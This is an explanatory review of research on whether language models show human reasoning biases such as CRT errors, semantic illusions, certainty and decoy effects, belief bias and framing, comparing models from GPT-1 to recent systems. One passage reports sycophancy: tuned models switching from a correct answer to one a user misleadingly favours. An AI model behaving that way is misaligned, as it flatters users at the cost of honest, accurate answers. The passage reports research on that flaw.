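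| | CRT puzzles: correct | CRT puzzles: intuitive errors | Illusions: correct | Illusions: intuitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-1 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 3% | 3% | 0% | 34% |
| text-davinci-001 | 3% | 70% | 6% | 80% |
| text-davinci-002 | 3% | 87% | 8% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 74% | 24% |
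| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% | 10% |

GPT-1 and GPT-2 failed nearly every CRT puzzle, but they rarely made the errors people typically make. The smaller GPT-3 models did much the same on the price puzzles: all of ada's and babbage's answers were atypical errors, as were 98% of curie's. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Kosinski said that the earliest models "couldn't really understand what was going on" (Reese, 2023, *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*).

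Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of these weak models. On the machine puzzles, babbage was correct 44% of the time and curie 42%, compared with 31% for people and 2% for text-davinci-003. The weak models probably did well by luck, because the correct number in the new machine puzzles is also the last number in the question, so a model that tends to repeat the end of its prompt will often be right.

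The three davinci models made intuitive errors on 70% to 87% of the CRT puzzles, compared with 55% for people. On the price puzzles, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer all 50 times. Smaller models began making intuitive errors on the illusions before they did on the price puzzles, probably because a model can fall for an illusion through a familiar association alone but has to subtract to get the tempting price. Curie, which is smaller than the davinci models, made intuitive errors on 70% of the illusions.

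In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the trap from each of their 150 puzzles as a control. For example, "The food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker" became "The food processor costs $40". Text-davinci-003 solved 95% of the simplified puzzles. In the paper's examples, the correct answer to the simplified puzzle is the tempting answer to the original. The model could therefore do the easy calculation, but it also did that calculation when the question called for a different one, much as people do when they answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

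Hagendorff and Fabi also found intuitive errors in models from other organizations. On their 200 questions, LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, made intuitive errors 63% of the time. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model built by an international group of researchers, made them 56% of the time. Intuitive errors generally became more common as OpenAI's models grew, but LLaMA made more of them than the much larger BLOOM, which suggests that size was not the only cause. Both are base models, so a model could acquire these errors from text prediction alone.

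The pattern reversed with ChatGPT, which made intuitive errors on 15% of the CRT puzzles, down from 80% for text-davinci-003. GPT-4 made none in this comparison. On the illusions, the share of correct answers rose from 18% for text-davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT and 88% for GPT-4. Since there were only 50 illusions, the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 is just seven questions, but the jump from text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT is far too large to be chance.

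Hagendorff and colleagues compare the automatic way a language model produces each word to System 1. They argue that this process itself had become more accurate, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 still solved most of the puzzles when told not to explain their reasoning. But they also say that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways from human thought, even when its answers look similar. Kosinski was bolder in the interview with Reese, asking why people take a behavior as a sign of understanding in a human but look for some other explanation when a model does the same.

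### ChatGPT's uneven results

The 150 puzzles are essentially three puzzles, each repeated 50 times with different objects and numbers, so an average over all of them can hide large differences between the types. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers, then the share of intuitive errors.

| | Prices | Machines | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% / 60% | 31% / 63% | 48% / 41% |
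| text-davinci-003 | 0% / 100% | 2% / 56% | 12% / 84% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 100% / 0% | 24% / 44% | 56% / 0% |
| GPT-4 | 100% / 0% | 86% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

ChatGPT went from no correct answers to all correct answers on the price puzzles, but did worse than people on the machine puzzles. All of its intuitive errors on the CRT were on the machine puzzles, where it made them 44% of the time, not far below text-davinci-003's 56%. On the doubling puzzles, it no longer gave the intuitive answer but still gave other wrong answers 44% of the time.

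The wording of the machine puzzles may have greatly affected the models' scores. Hagendorff and Fabi's earlier set was closer to the original CRT. Each puzzle stated how long a job takes and then asked about a larger group. For example, if 4 people sew 4 jackets in 4 hours, how long would 8 people need to sew 8 jackets? ChatGPT solved 78% of these and made intuitive errors on 10%. The later set put the question before the information, and ChatGPT solved only 24%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 98% to 86%. The order of the sentences is only one possible cause, because the numbers in the puzzles also changed and OpenAI may have updated the models between the two rounds of testing. But both sets require the same reasoning, so a model that had reliably mastered it should have scored about the same on each.

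The case for GPT-4 is much stronger. When it was free to explain its reasoning, its published overall score was 96% (the last preprint gives 95% in one place and 96% in another). It never gave the tempting answer to a CRT puzzle, and all of its failures were on the machine puzzles. When the researchers told it to answer as briefly as possible without explaining, it gave the tempting answer to 14% of the price puzzles and 16% of the machine puzzles. Reese's article reports that GPT-4 was right on nearly 80% of such tests when it used chain-of-thought reasoning. This lower figure appears to be the share of all its answers that were both correct and worked out in writing. About another 16% were correct without written steps.

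### How the paper's claim changed

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski posted the first version of their study, *Machine intuition: Uncovering human-like intuitive decision-making in GPT-3.5*, in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. At that stage they reported that a language model made human-like errors, and the title did not mention the errors disappearing. OpenAI classed text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5 at the time, although the published article calls it GPT-3.

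*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* is a retitled version of an earlier paper, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 added. It is often dated 2022, when the earlier version appeared, even though GPT-4 came out in 2023.

In June 2023, Hagendorff and Fabi posted a separate version, claiming in its title that the biases emerged in language models "and Disappeared in GPT-4". In that version, text-davinci-003 answered 10.5% of the 200 questions correctly, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%. Intuitive errors fell from 83% to 8% and then to 2%. These figures differ from the published ones because the researchers later rewrote many of the questions.

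The title of the article published in October 2023 ends "but disappeared in ChatGPT". Hagendorff and colleagues call the two later models ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so "ChatGPT" covers both. The title therefore need not mean that the first ChatGPT model had already lost the errors, which would be a stronger claim than the one made in June. On the CRT puzzles, GPT-4's errors disappeared completely only when the model was free to explain its reasoning. On the illusions, GPT-4 still made intuitive errors 10% of the time, and the first ChatGPT model did so 24% of the time.

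The description of the newer models also became more careful. In June, Hagendorff and Fabi wrote in their abstract that ChatGPT and GPT-4 perform "in a hyperrational manner", and the revised version of the 2022 preprint has the same phrase. The published article's abstract says only that ChatGPT models tend to respond correctly and avoid the traps. This is a better summary, because a model can solve all of these puzzles without being rational in general.

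### The same puzzles in 2026

More recent models have done at least as well as GPT-4. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 150 puzzles to Jev, a model that chooses among listed options without writing out any reasoning. Jev was correct on 99% and chose the tempting answer on 1%. It also got 96% right on control versions in which the tempting answer was correct, so it was not just avoiding answers that looked too easy. However, Jev had four options, while people and the OpenAI models had to produce their own answers. A model that sees the correct answer in a list can check it against the question.

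Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, tried to bring the human errors back to see whether language models could stand in for people in social research, which would require some of them to make mistakes. They told each model to play a person with a given personality and level of cognitive reflection, then gave it eight trick questions. One asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, because a hole is empty, but it is tempting to answer 27 cubic feet.

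OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting answer in 2,400. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none in about 15,000, even when playing people with the lowest level of reflection. But Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, gave tempting answers 33% of the time on the four questions from an established test, the same rate that Weatherhead and colleagues estimated for people who had not seen the questions before.

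This match with people held only on average. Half of the characters played by Claude Sonnet 5 got every question right and the other half made all the errors, whereas most people get some questions right and some wrong. Most of the errors disappeared when Weatherhead and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning. If the errors came from answering too quickly, turning it off should have caused more of them. This suggests that Claude Sonnet 5 was using its reasoning to work out what a less reflective person would say. Such a model can still give the tempting answers, but it no longer does so by default.

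### When overlooking a mistake is reasonable

Hagendorff and colleagues question whether the tempting answers are really faults. Some psychologists judge a way of thinking by its "ecological rationality", or how well it suits the situations where people normally use it. Trick questions are unusual because their author is trying to mislead. In ordinary conversation people take turns quickly, and checking every sentence for false assumptions would cause constant interruptions. It may be better to overlook a small slip and answer the question the speaker evidently meant to ask.

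One of the 50 illusions is a question about which bird accompanies Minerva, "the Greek goddess of wisdom". Minerva was Roman, so the study counts the reply "the owl" as an intuitive error, though it probably tells the speaker what they wanted to know. Another question is why George W. Bush invaded Iran. An answer that doesn't correct the mistake could confirm a false belief about which country the United States invaded. Hagendorff and colleagues also note that false statements by language models are a serious problem.

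The defense works better for illusions than for the CRT, because someone who asks what the ball costs doesn't benefit from the wrong answer of ten cents. The defense also complicates the comparison with people on the illusions. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly and people 26%, but the gap may partly reflect GPT-4's greater readiness to correct the speaker. The follow-up questions don't settle this, since they show only that a model had the relevant knowledge.

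### What the study did not test

All 200 questions have a right answer or a false assumption to point out. None of them tests framing, anchoring or the certainty effect, so the results cannot show whether GPT-4 would choose the same program in both versions of the disease problem. Reese's article says that the models can outperform humans in basic tests of "reasoning and decision-making", but the study supports only the claim about reasoning.

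Hagendorff and colleagues point out that people who do well on the CRT and on semantic illusions also tend to make less biased, more reflective decisions. If the same were true of language models, GPT-4's scores would be indirect evidence that it makes better decisions too.

But abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. Weatherhead and colleagues found that scores on their two sets of trick questions had a rank correlation of 0.36 among people, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.97 among the characters played by each of the three models whose scores varied. Role-playing is a special case, but the result shows that two tests can be related very differently in a model than in people.

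In a more direct example, Yang and colleagues had Jev play simple games against an opponent described as rational, with all the payoffs listed in a table. In some games, the move with the highest average payoff was a mistake, because a rational opponent would never make the moves that produced the high payoffs. Jev chose the mistaken move in 53% to 71% of these games, depending on how many steps of reasoning they required. When the researchers told it what the opponent would do, it chose correctly at least 97% of the time. Jev often took the tempting option in these games even though it had avoided almost every trap in the CRT puzzles.

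## The case that tuning kept or strengthened human biases

In 2023, other teams tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 or closely related models on different problems from those Hagendorff and colleagues used, and concluded that human-like biases had survived or grown stronger. Itzhak and colleagues made the most direct case, in a study released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. They compared base models with tuned ones and found that tuning mostly pushed the models' answers further in the direction of human biases.

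### How the bias score works

Itzhak and colleagues studied the certainty effect and two other biases. One of these is the decoy effect, in which adding a third option that is plainly worse than one of the original two shifts people's choice between those two. Suppose a shop sells one phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another for $350 with a rating of 60. It then adds a third phone, also rated 60, for $438. Nobody has a reason to buy the third phone, because the $350 one has the same rating and costs less, but adding it tends to move people from the $130 phone to the $350 one.

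Belief bias means judging an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. For example, people may accept the argument that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the transparent gems could all be other stones. People spot the flaw more easily when the same argument is about invented things such as "zint" and "thade".

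The researchers generated two sets of prompts for each bias. Treatment prompts contained the feature that triggers the bias, and control prompts left it out. The certainty effect had 336 control and 504 treatment prompts, belief bias had 672 of each, and the decoy effect had 432 and 5,184, spread over frying pans, phones, cars and real estate. In each prompt, one answer was the target, and the score compares how often the model chose it:

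bias score = (share of treatment prompts in which the model chose the target) − (share of control prompts in which it chose the target)

A model that chooses the target in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's choices shifted in the same direction as humans' choices.

For the certainty effect, the target is the smaller prize, such as $3,000, which is certain in the treatment prompts but has a 25% chance in the control prompts. For the decoy effect, the target is the product that makes the decoy look bad by comparison. Itzhak and colleagues scored decoys that favored the cheaper product separately from those that favored the more expensive one.

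For belief bias, the target is the correct verdict. In the treatment prompts, belief and logic agree, because valid arguments have believable conclusions and invalid arguments have unbelievable ones. The control prompts use invented words. A high score therefore means that a model judges arguments better when belief points to the right verdict. The score does not directly count cases like the diamonds example, where belief points to the wrong verdict.

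### Scores before and after tuning

Among GPT-3 models, Itzhak and colleagues compared davinci with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They also tested two openly available models against their tuned versions: Google's T5 against Flan-T5, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B against Mistral-Instruct.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy favoring cheaper product | Decoy favoring expensive product |
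|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

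The certainty and belief scores are higher for the tuned models in all three families. Most of the differences are statistically significant, but T5's rise on the certainty effect and GPT-3's first step on valid arguments are not. Text-davinci-003's certainty score of 0.67 is higher than the 0.45 that people's choices on Kahneman and Tversky's original problem would give. But Itzhak and colleagues did not test people, and their prompts used many other amounts.

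The T5 and Mistral pairs are the best evidence that tuning itself raised the scores, since davinci and text-davinci-002 also differ in their base models. Itzhak and colleagues attribute the further rise in text-davinci-003 to RLHF, but they acknowledge that they can't be sure because OpenAI published too little about the model's training.

The decoy results are mixed. Mistral-Instruct showed the human effect when the decoy favored the expensive product but not when it favored the cheaper one, and Flan-T5 did the reverse. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 because it already chose the more expensive product almost every time when there were only two, so a decoy could hardly increase that preference, and it sometimes chose the still more expensive decoy itself. Choosing the decoy is worse than the human bias, which still leaves people with a sensible product.

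### What a score of zero means

Davinci got negative decoy scores because it nearly always chose the last option, whatever it was, instead of comparing the products. The prompts used every possible order, so a model that always chose the last option would choose the target half the time when there are two products and a third of the time when there are three. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17, which is almost exactly what davinci got.

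This also matters for the main result, because a model can score zero for a bias either by choosing consistently or by ignoring the question. A model that always chooses the last of two gambles will take the $3,000 half the time whether or not it is certain, so it will score zero for the certainty effect. Itzhak and colleagues describe this habit only for the decoy problems, but davinci's score of exactly 0.00 for certainty is what the same habit would produce. A model that calls every argument valid will likewise score zero for belief bias.

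In the tests of belief bias, the models from davinci to text-davinci-003 became more accurate at judging arguments as their bias scores rose. Among other things, tuning probably made the models able to respond to what a question is about, which a model must do before it can show any bias.

Itzhak and colleagues tested this possibility by putting practice examples before each problem to show the models the format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. With these examples, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that the tuned version scored without them. At least one base model therefore already had the bias but showed little of it until the examples made the format clear. The other base models' scores stayed low even with the examples, so unfamiliarity with the format cannot explain every case.

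Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two kinds of model differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, after correcting for answers a model favors regardless of the question. They acknowledge that this difference might have influenced the results, although a small check on the tuned models gave similar scores under both methods.

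### GPT-4's scores

GPT-4 sometimes refused to choose, so Itzhak and colleagues compared it with text-davinci-003 after giving both models one practice example.

| | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Decoy favoring cheaper product | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Decoy favoring expensive product | 0.00 | 0.38 |

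Itzhak and colleagues correctly conclude that GPT-4 is biased too, but its scores do not continue the upward trend. Its certainty score is less than half of text-davinci-003's, and its belief scores are slightly lower. It also judged 84% of the arguments correctly, more than any of the GPT-3 models. They suggest that training on mathematical problems may have helped. The clear exception is the decoy effect for expensive products, where GPT-4 has the highest score of any model they tested.

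These scores are also sensitive to small changes in the test. A single practice example cut text-davinci-003's certainty score from 0.67 to 0.43, a drop about as large as the gap between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4.

### The earlier report of a certainty effect

Binz and Schulz reported a certainty effect in GPT-3, whereas Itzhak and colleagues found none in davinci. If the "Davinci" that Binz and Schulz used was an early tuned version, the results do not conflict, because Itzhak and colleagues also found the effect in text-davinci-002, which scored 0.24. Itzhak and colleagues cite the earlier work as evidence about base models, but Binz and Schulz's description of their method does not establish that they used one.

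Even if both teams used the base model, a difference in method could explain the disagreement. Binz and Schulz compared the probabilities of GPT-3's choices, whereas Itzhak and colleagues counted only a base model's most probable answer. Suppose the probability of choosing the riskier option rose from 10% to 40%. Only the first method would detect this shift, because the less risky option would be the more probable answer both times.

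### Whether the biases come from tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) qualified the original claim in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that tuning lowered two of its three scores. The certainty score fell from 0.00 to −0.13, and the score for belief bias on valid arguments fell from 0.04 to −0.32. The score for belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

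The researchers then asked whether a tuned model's biases depend more on its base model or on its tuning data. They tuned OLMo and T5 each on its own usual data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including framing and anchoring.

Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared tuning data. On a measure of how cleanly groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. Versions of Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 2 that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from the first stage of training, on ordinary text, and that tuning makes smaller adjustments.

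The groups overlapped a great deal, as the low scores show. Every model in this comparison had also been tuned, so the experiment is evidence that the base model shapes which biases appear after tuning, but not that those biases were visible before. The two studies could both be right if a base model picks up tendencies from human text but shows little of them because it barely responds to the question, and tuning then brings them out. Base Mistral's response to practice examples fits this account.

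The repeated runs also showed that, for some biases, the same base model tuned on the same data could score near zero with one random seed and much higher with another. This complicates older comparisons. OpenAI released only one text-davinci-002 and one text-davinci-003, so some of the difference between them could be due to chance, which testing with more prompts would not reveal.

More recent evidence suggests that tuning strengthens a different weakness, the tendency to follow misleading cues. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added such cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark favoring a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the cued answer. In four of five model families, the base version switched at most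 4% as often as the tuned one. The base version of Llama 3.1 switched 11 times, compared with about 5,950 for the tuned version.

The exception was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose base version switched more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used tuned models to filter the training text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, but they could not test the idea. The results show that tuning can make a model much more responsive to parts of a prompt that should not affect its answer, although deferring to a user's hint is not one of the classic human biases.

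### Learning bad reasoning from good

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, argue that even if models' human biases come from human text, cleaning that text of bad reasoning might not remove them, because people's good and bad reasoning follow the same pattern. They rely on the erotetic (question-related) theory of reason, which Koralus and others had developed to explain human reasoning. According to the theory, people treat incoming information as raising a question and then try to answer it as directly as possible.

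Suppose a hand of cards contains either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack, and you learn that it contains an ace. Most people conclude that it also contains a queen. The theory explains this in three steps:

1. The first statement raises a question: is this the ace-and-queen situation or the king-and-jack situation?
2. The news of an ace seems to answer it: this is the ace-and-queen situation.
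3. That situation includes a queen, so there must be a queen.

But the hand could contain a king, a jack and an ace, with no queen. The same three steps give a correct answer if the first statement is "If there is an ace, there is a king". The question is then whether the hand has both an ace and a king, or no ace. Learning that there is an ace answers this question, and it validly follows that there is a king.

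The difference appears when the reasoner asks whether the king-and-jack situation might also include an ace. There are now three possibilities. Learning that there is an ace leaves two, and only one of those includes a queen. The conclusion about the queen no longer follows, while the valid conclusion about the king still holds after any such question. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica call a judgment that survives all further questions an "erotetic equilibrium". Reaching one is often too much work, so people usually stop early.

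They apply the same idea to choices. Someone with money set aside for fun is more likely to buy a video when the alternative is "don't buy it" than when it is "save the money for other purchases". Because the person wants to have fun, they favor the video until they remember that the money could buy other fun later.

On this theory, a model trained only on examples of sound everyday reasoning would learn to answer questions directly, and would learn the typical fallacies along with that habit. If errors instead came from special mental shortcuts, as other theories hold, a model might not learn those shortcuts from good examples.

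### Sixty-one problems

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested the prediction in March 2023 with 61 problems, mostly from Koralus's book on the theory. They included the Linda problem, Wason's cards and a decoy problem about magazine subscriptions. Psychologists had documented how people answer many of the 61 problems, but for others the "human" answer was only what the theory predicted.

The study compared text-davinci-003, labeled GPT-3 in the paper, with ChatGPT and GPT-4. All three were tuned models, so the study tests whether human-like fallacies became more or less common as OpenAI's tuned models improved, but not what tuning does to a base model.

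Each model was given every problem in two forms. In one, it had to produce a conclusion ("What, if anything, follows?"), and in the other, it had to say whether the predicted conclusion followed.

| | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced the predicted fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Endorsed the predicted fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
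| Endorsed a correct answer | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| Correct in both forms | 30% | 30% | 59% |

The study's main result is the rise from 18% to 34%, or about ten more problems out of 61, which is unlikely to be chance. But the fallacies did not keep increasing from ChatGPT to GPT-4, and the small changes in how often the models endorsed a fallacy could easily be chance. GPT-4 produced significantly more fallacies than it endorsed, so it could often recognize a conclusion as invalid even though it would have drawn that conclusion itself.

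GPT-4 also reasoned best of the three models. Its lead over text-davinci-003 in producing correct answers could be due to chance, but its leads in endorsing correct answers and in doing both are clear. The grading probably understates its progress, because Koralus and Wang-Maścianica counted an answer as correct even if the explanation was nonsense, as text-davinci-003's often was.

Correct answers and predicted fallacies could both become more common because other errors almost disappeared. When the models had to produce a conclusion, 26% of text-davinci-003's answers were neither correct nor the predicted fallacy, compared with 19% of ChatGPT's and 2% of GPT-4's. The predicted fallacies therefore rose from about 41% of text-davinci-003's errors to 94% of GPT-4's. This resembles the earlier stage in Hagendorff and colleagues' results, when intuitive errors replaced atypical ones.

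Some of GPT-4's answers closely resembled the process the theory describes. In one problem, GPT-4 was told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. It was then told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. It replied that the first part of the either-or statement was true, so Jane was looking at the TV. In a similar problem about cards, GPT-4 made the error when the either-or statement came first but not when it came second. People also make fewer errors when the either-or statement comes second. The theory predicts this because it is hard to treat a fact as the answer to a question that has not come up yet.

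If fallacies come from asking too few questions, making a model ask more should reduce them. An experiment by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gives this theory limited support. They took problems that had produced fallacies and told the models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. This prevented 14 of ChatGPT's 17 fallacies, whereas telling it to reason step by step prevented only four. But the questioning instructions did no better than the step-by-step ones for text-davinci-003, where each prevented four of eight fallacies, or for GPT-4, where they prevented seven of 19 and the step-by-step ones prevented eight.

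### A larger test on newer models

Koralus later joined Richardson, Kearns and colleagues in a much larger test of the theory, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025). They used a program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and set them in unfamiliar worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models could not have memorized the answers. They gave the problems to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 from early 2025, and measured each model's general strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers.

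In stronger models, the predicted fallacies made up a larger share of the errors, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.36. Neither the absolute number of fallacies nor accuracy was significantly related to model strength. Accuracy averaged 41% and ranged from 19% to 92%. The result therefore supports only the claim that stronger models' errors were more human-like, which is narrower than the claim the 2023 study supported. The lack of improvement is surprising, given how much better the strongest models were at other reasoning tasks.

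Richardson and colleagues confirmed the order effect on a much larger scale. Reversing the premises does not change what logically follows from them, but it turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers. Most of the other models also improved significantly.

### Demonstrations with single answers

A third study, Talboy and Fuller's *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), is easier to read but much weaker as evidence. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Google's chatbot Bard on several classic problems in March 2023, then repeated the test in August and added GPT-4. They recorded one answer per problem on each date, and their instructions began by asking the model to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials". A model may therefore have given a typical human answer because it was following this instruction.

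Their most interesting result is on the disease problem. On both dates, ChatGPT chose the certain outcome when the wording was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about deaths. GPT-4 did the same in August, even though it had calculated under each wording that the two programs had the same expected result. It favored the certain program because that program guaranteed that 200 people would live, and the gamble because it offered a chance that nobody would die. Bard chose the certain outcome under both wordings in August.

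Other answers changed between the two dates. ChatGPT and Bard both got the hospital problem wrong in March and right in August. On a problem about the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, ChatGPT went from the correct 7.7% to a guess of 40% to 50%, while Bard went from a wrong answer to a nearly correct one. Because each model gave only one answer per problem on each date, chance could explain these changes just as well as model updates could.

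Talboy and Fuller's anchoring test does not show anchoring, because they did not ask the models for an estimate, where anchoring would appear. They told the models that a wheel of fortune had stopped at 95 and asked only whether this was higher or lower than the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They took the correct figure to be 100%, since every African country is a member. But Tversky and Kahneman had asked what share of UN members are African, which is about 28%. On that reading, GPT-4's answer of "higher" was correct, and so was Bard's figure of 28%, which Talboy and Fuller counted as misinformation.

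### One model, opposite trends

Text-davinci-003 compared differently with other models in each of the three larger studies from 2023. On Hagendorff and colleagues' Cognitive Reflection Test puzzles, it made intuitive errors 80% of the time, while its successors made far fewer. On Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's problems, it produced the fewest human-like fallacies, and its successors produced more. In Itzhak and colleagues' tests, it showed the strongest certainty effect and belief bias of the GPT-3 models, and GPT-4 scored lower.

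These trends can all be real, because the studies used different kinds of problems. A model has to understand a problem fairly well before it will give the intuitive wrong answer. On any one kind of problem, human-like errors may therefore rise as models progress from nonsense to plausible mistakes, then fall as they learn to find the right answer. Text-davinci-003 could do the simple arithmetic that leads to the wrong answer on the CRT puzzles, so it was probably near the peak for human-like errors, and ChatGPT was already past it. On the logic problems, text-davinci-003 still made many errors of other kinds, so its successors could make fewer errors in total but more human-like ones.

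This explanation implies that the fallacies should eventually decline in stronger models. Richardson and colleagues found no such decline among models up to early 2025, although the strongest models since then are far more capable. The explanation also applies only to problems with a right answer that a model can learn to find. Itzhak and colleagues based much of their case on the certainty and decoy effects, which concern choices with no right answer.

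## Questions with a right answer and questions of preference

Hagendorff et al. and Itzhak et al. could both be right if newer models were becoming more accurate about facts and logic while their choices became more human-like. Bini, Cong et al. (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, report this pattern in four families of models. Two studies that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for many of the same biases only partly support it.

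### Ten belief questions and six preference questions

Bini and colleagues took sixteen questions from research on human biases. Ten concern beliefs about what is true or how likely something is, so the answers can be judged by logic or probability theory. These include the hospital problem, the Linda problem, Wason's cards and an anchoring question. The other six concern preferences about risk or about waiting for money, and the researchers judge those answers mainly by expected utility theory.

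They gave the questions to three models, a large recent one, a smaller version and an older one, from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The current draft is from January 2026, but most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe systems now several generations old.

Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classified each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four.

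The other families followed the same trend on average. The large recent models were 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer a belief question correctly. On preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to give a rational answer and 27 points more likely to give a human-like one.

These estimates come from thousands of answers but only six preference questions, so one or two unusual questions could account for much of the trend. The comparison between large and small models is even weaker. The paper treats GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher on the general knowledge test the paper uses to describe the models.

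The table shows how often the four large recent models gave the human-like answer to each preference question.

| Human-like answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a sure gain, but gambles when the same outcomes appear as losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Prefers a 0.1% chance of $5,000 to $5, but a sure $5 loss to a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
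| Drives five minutes to save $5 on a $15 item, but not on a $125 item | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bets on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mix, whichever color wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

### The same sums as gains and as losses

Binz and Schulz had used the problem in the first row to test GPT-3 for framing. The player gets either $1,000 and a choice between gains or $2,000 and a choice between losses. Each choice is between a certain $500 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing.

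Let *w* be the money the player had to begin with. The certain option leaves *w* + 1,000 + 500 in the gain version and *w* + 2,000 − 500 in the loss version, which are both *w* + 1,500. The gamble leaves either *w* + 1,000 or *w* + 2,000 in both versions, with equal chances. According to expected utility theory, the player therefore makes the same comparison twice:

*u*(*w* + 1,500) against ½ *u*(*w* + 1,000) + ½ *u*(*w* + 2,000)

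The left side is larger for a cautious player, who takes the certain option in both versions, while the right side is larger for a player who enjoys risk, who gambles in both. Most people take the certain option in the gain version and gamble in the loss version. A utility function allows this only if the two sides are exactly equal.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this inconsistent pair of answers in all 100 trials, whereas GPT-3's probability of gambling had risen by only 10 percentage points between the two versions. The newer models did this even though Bini and colleagues gave them both versions in a single prompt. However, the prompt told them to treat each scenario as completely separate, which may have made them less likely to detect that the sums were the same.

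Llama 3 70B took the certain option every time. The study classifies this as rational, but it groups gambling both times under "other" with answers that are inconsistent in the opposite direction from people's. Expected utility theory does not support that distinction, since always gambling is as coherent as always taking the certain option.

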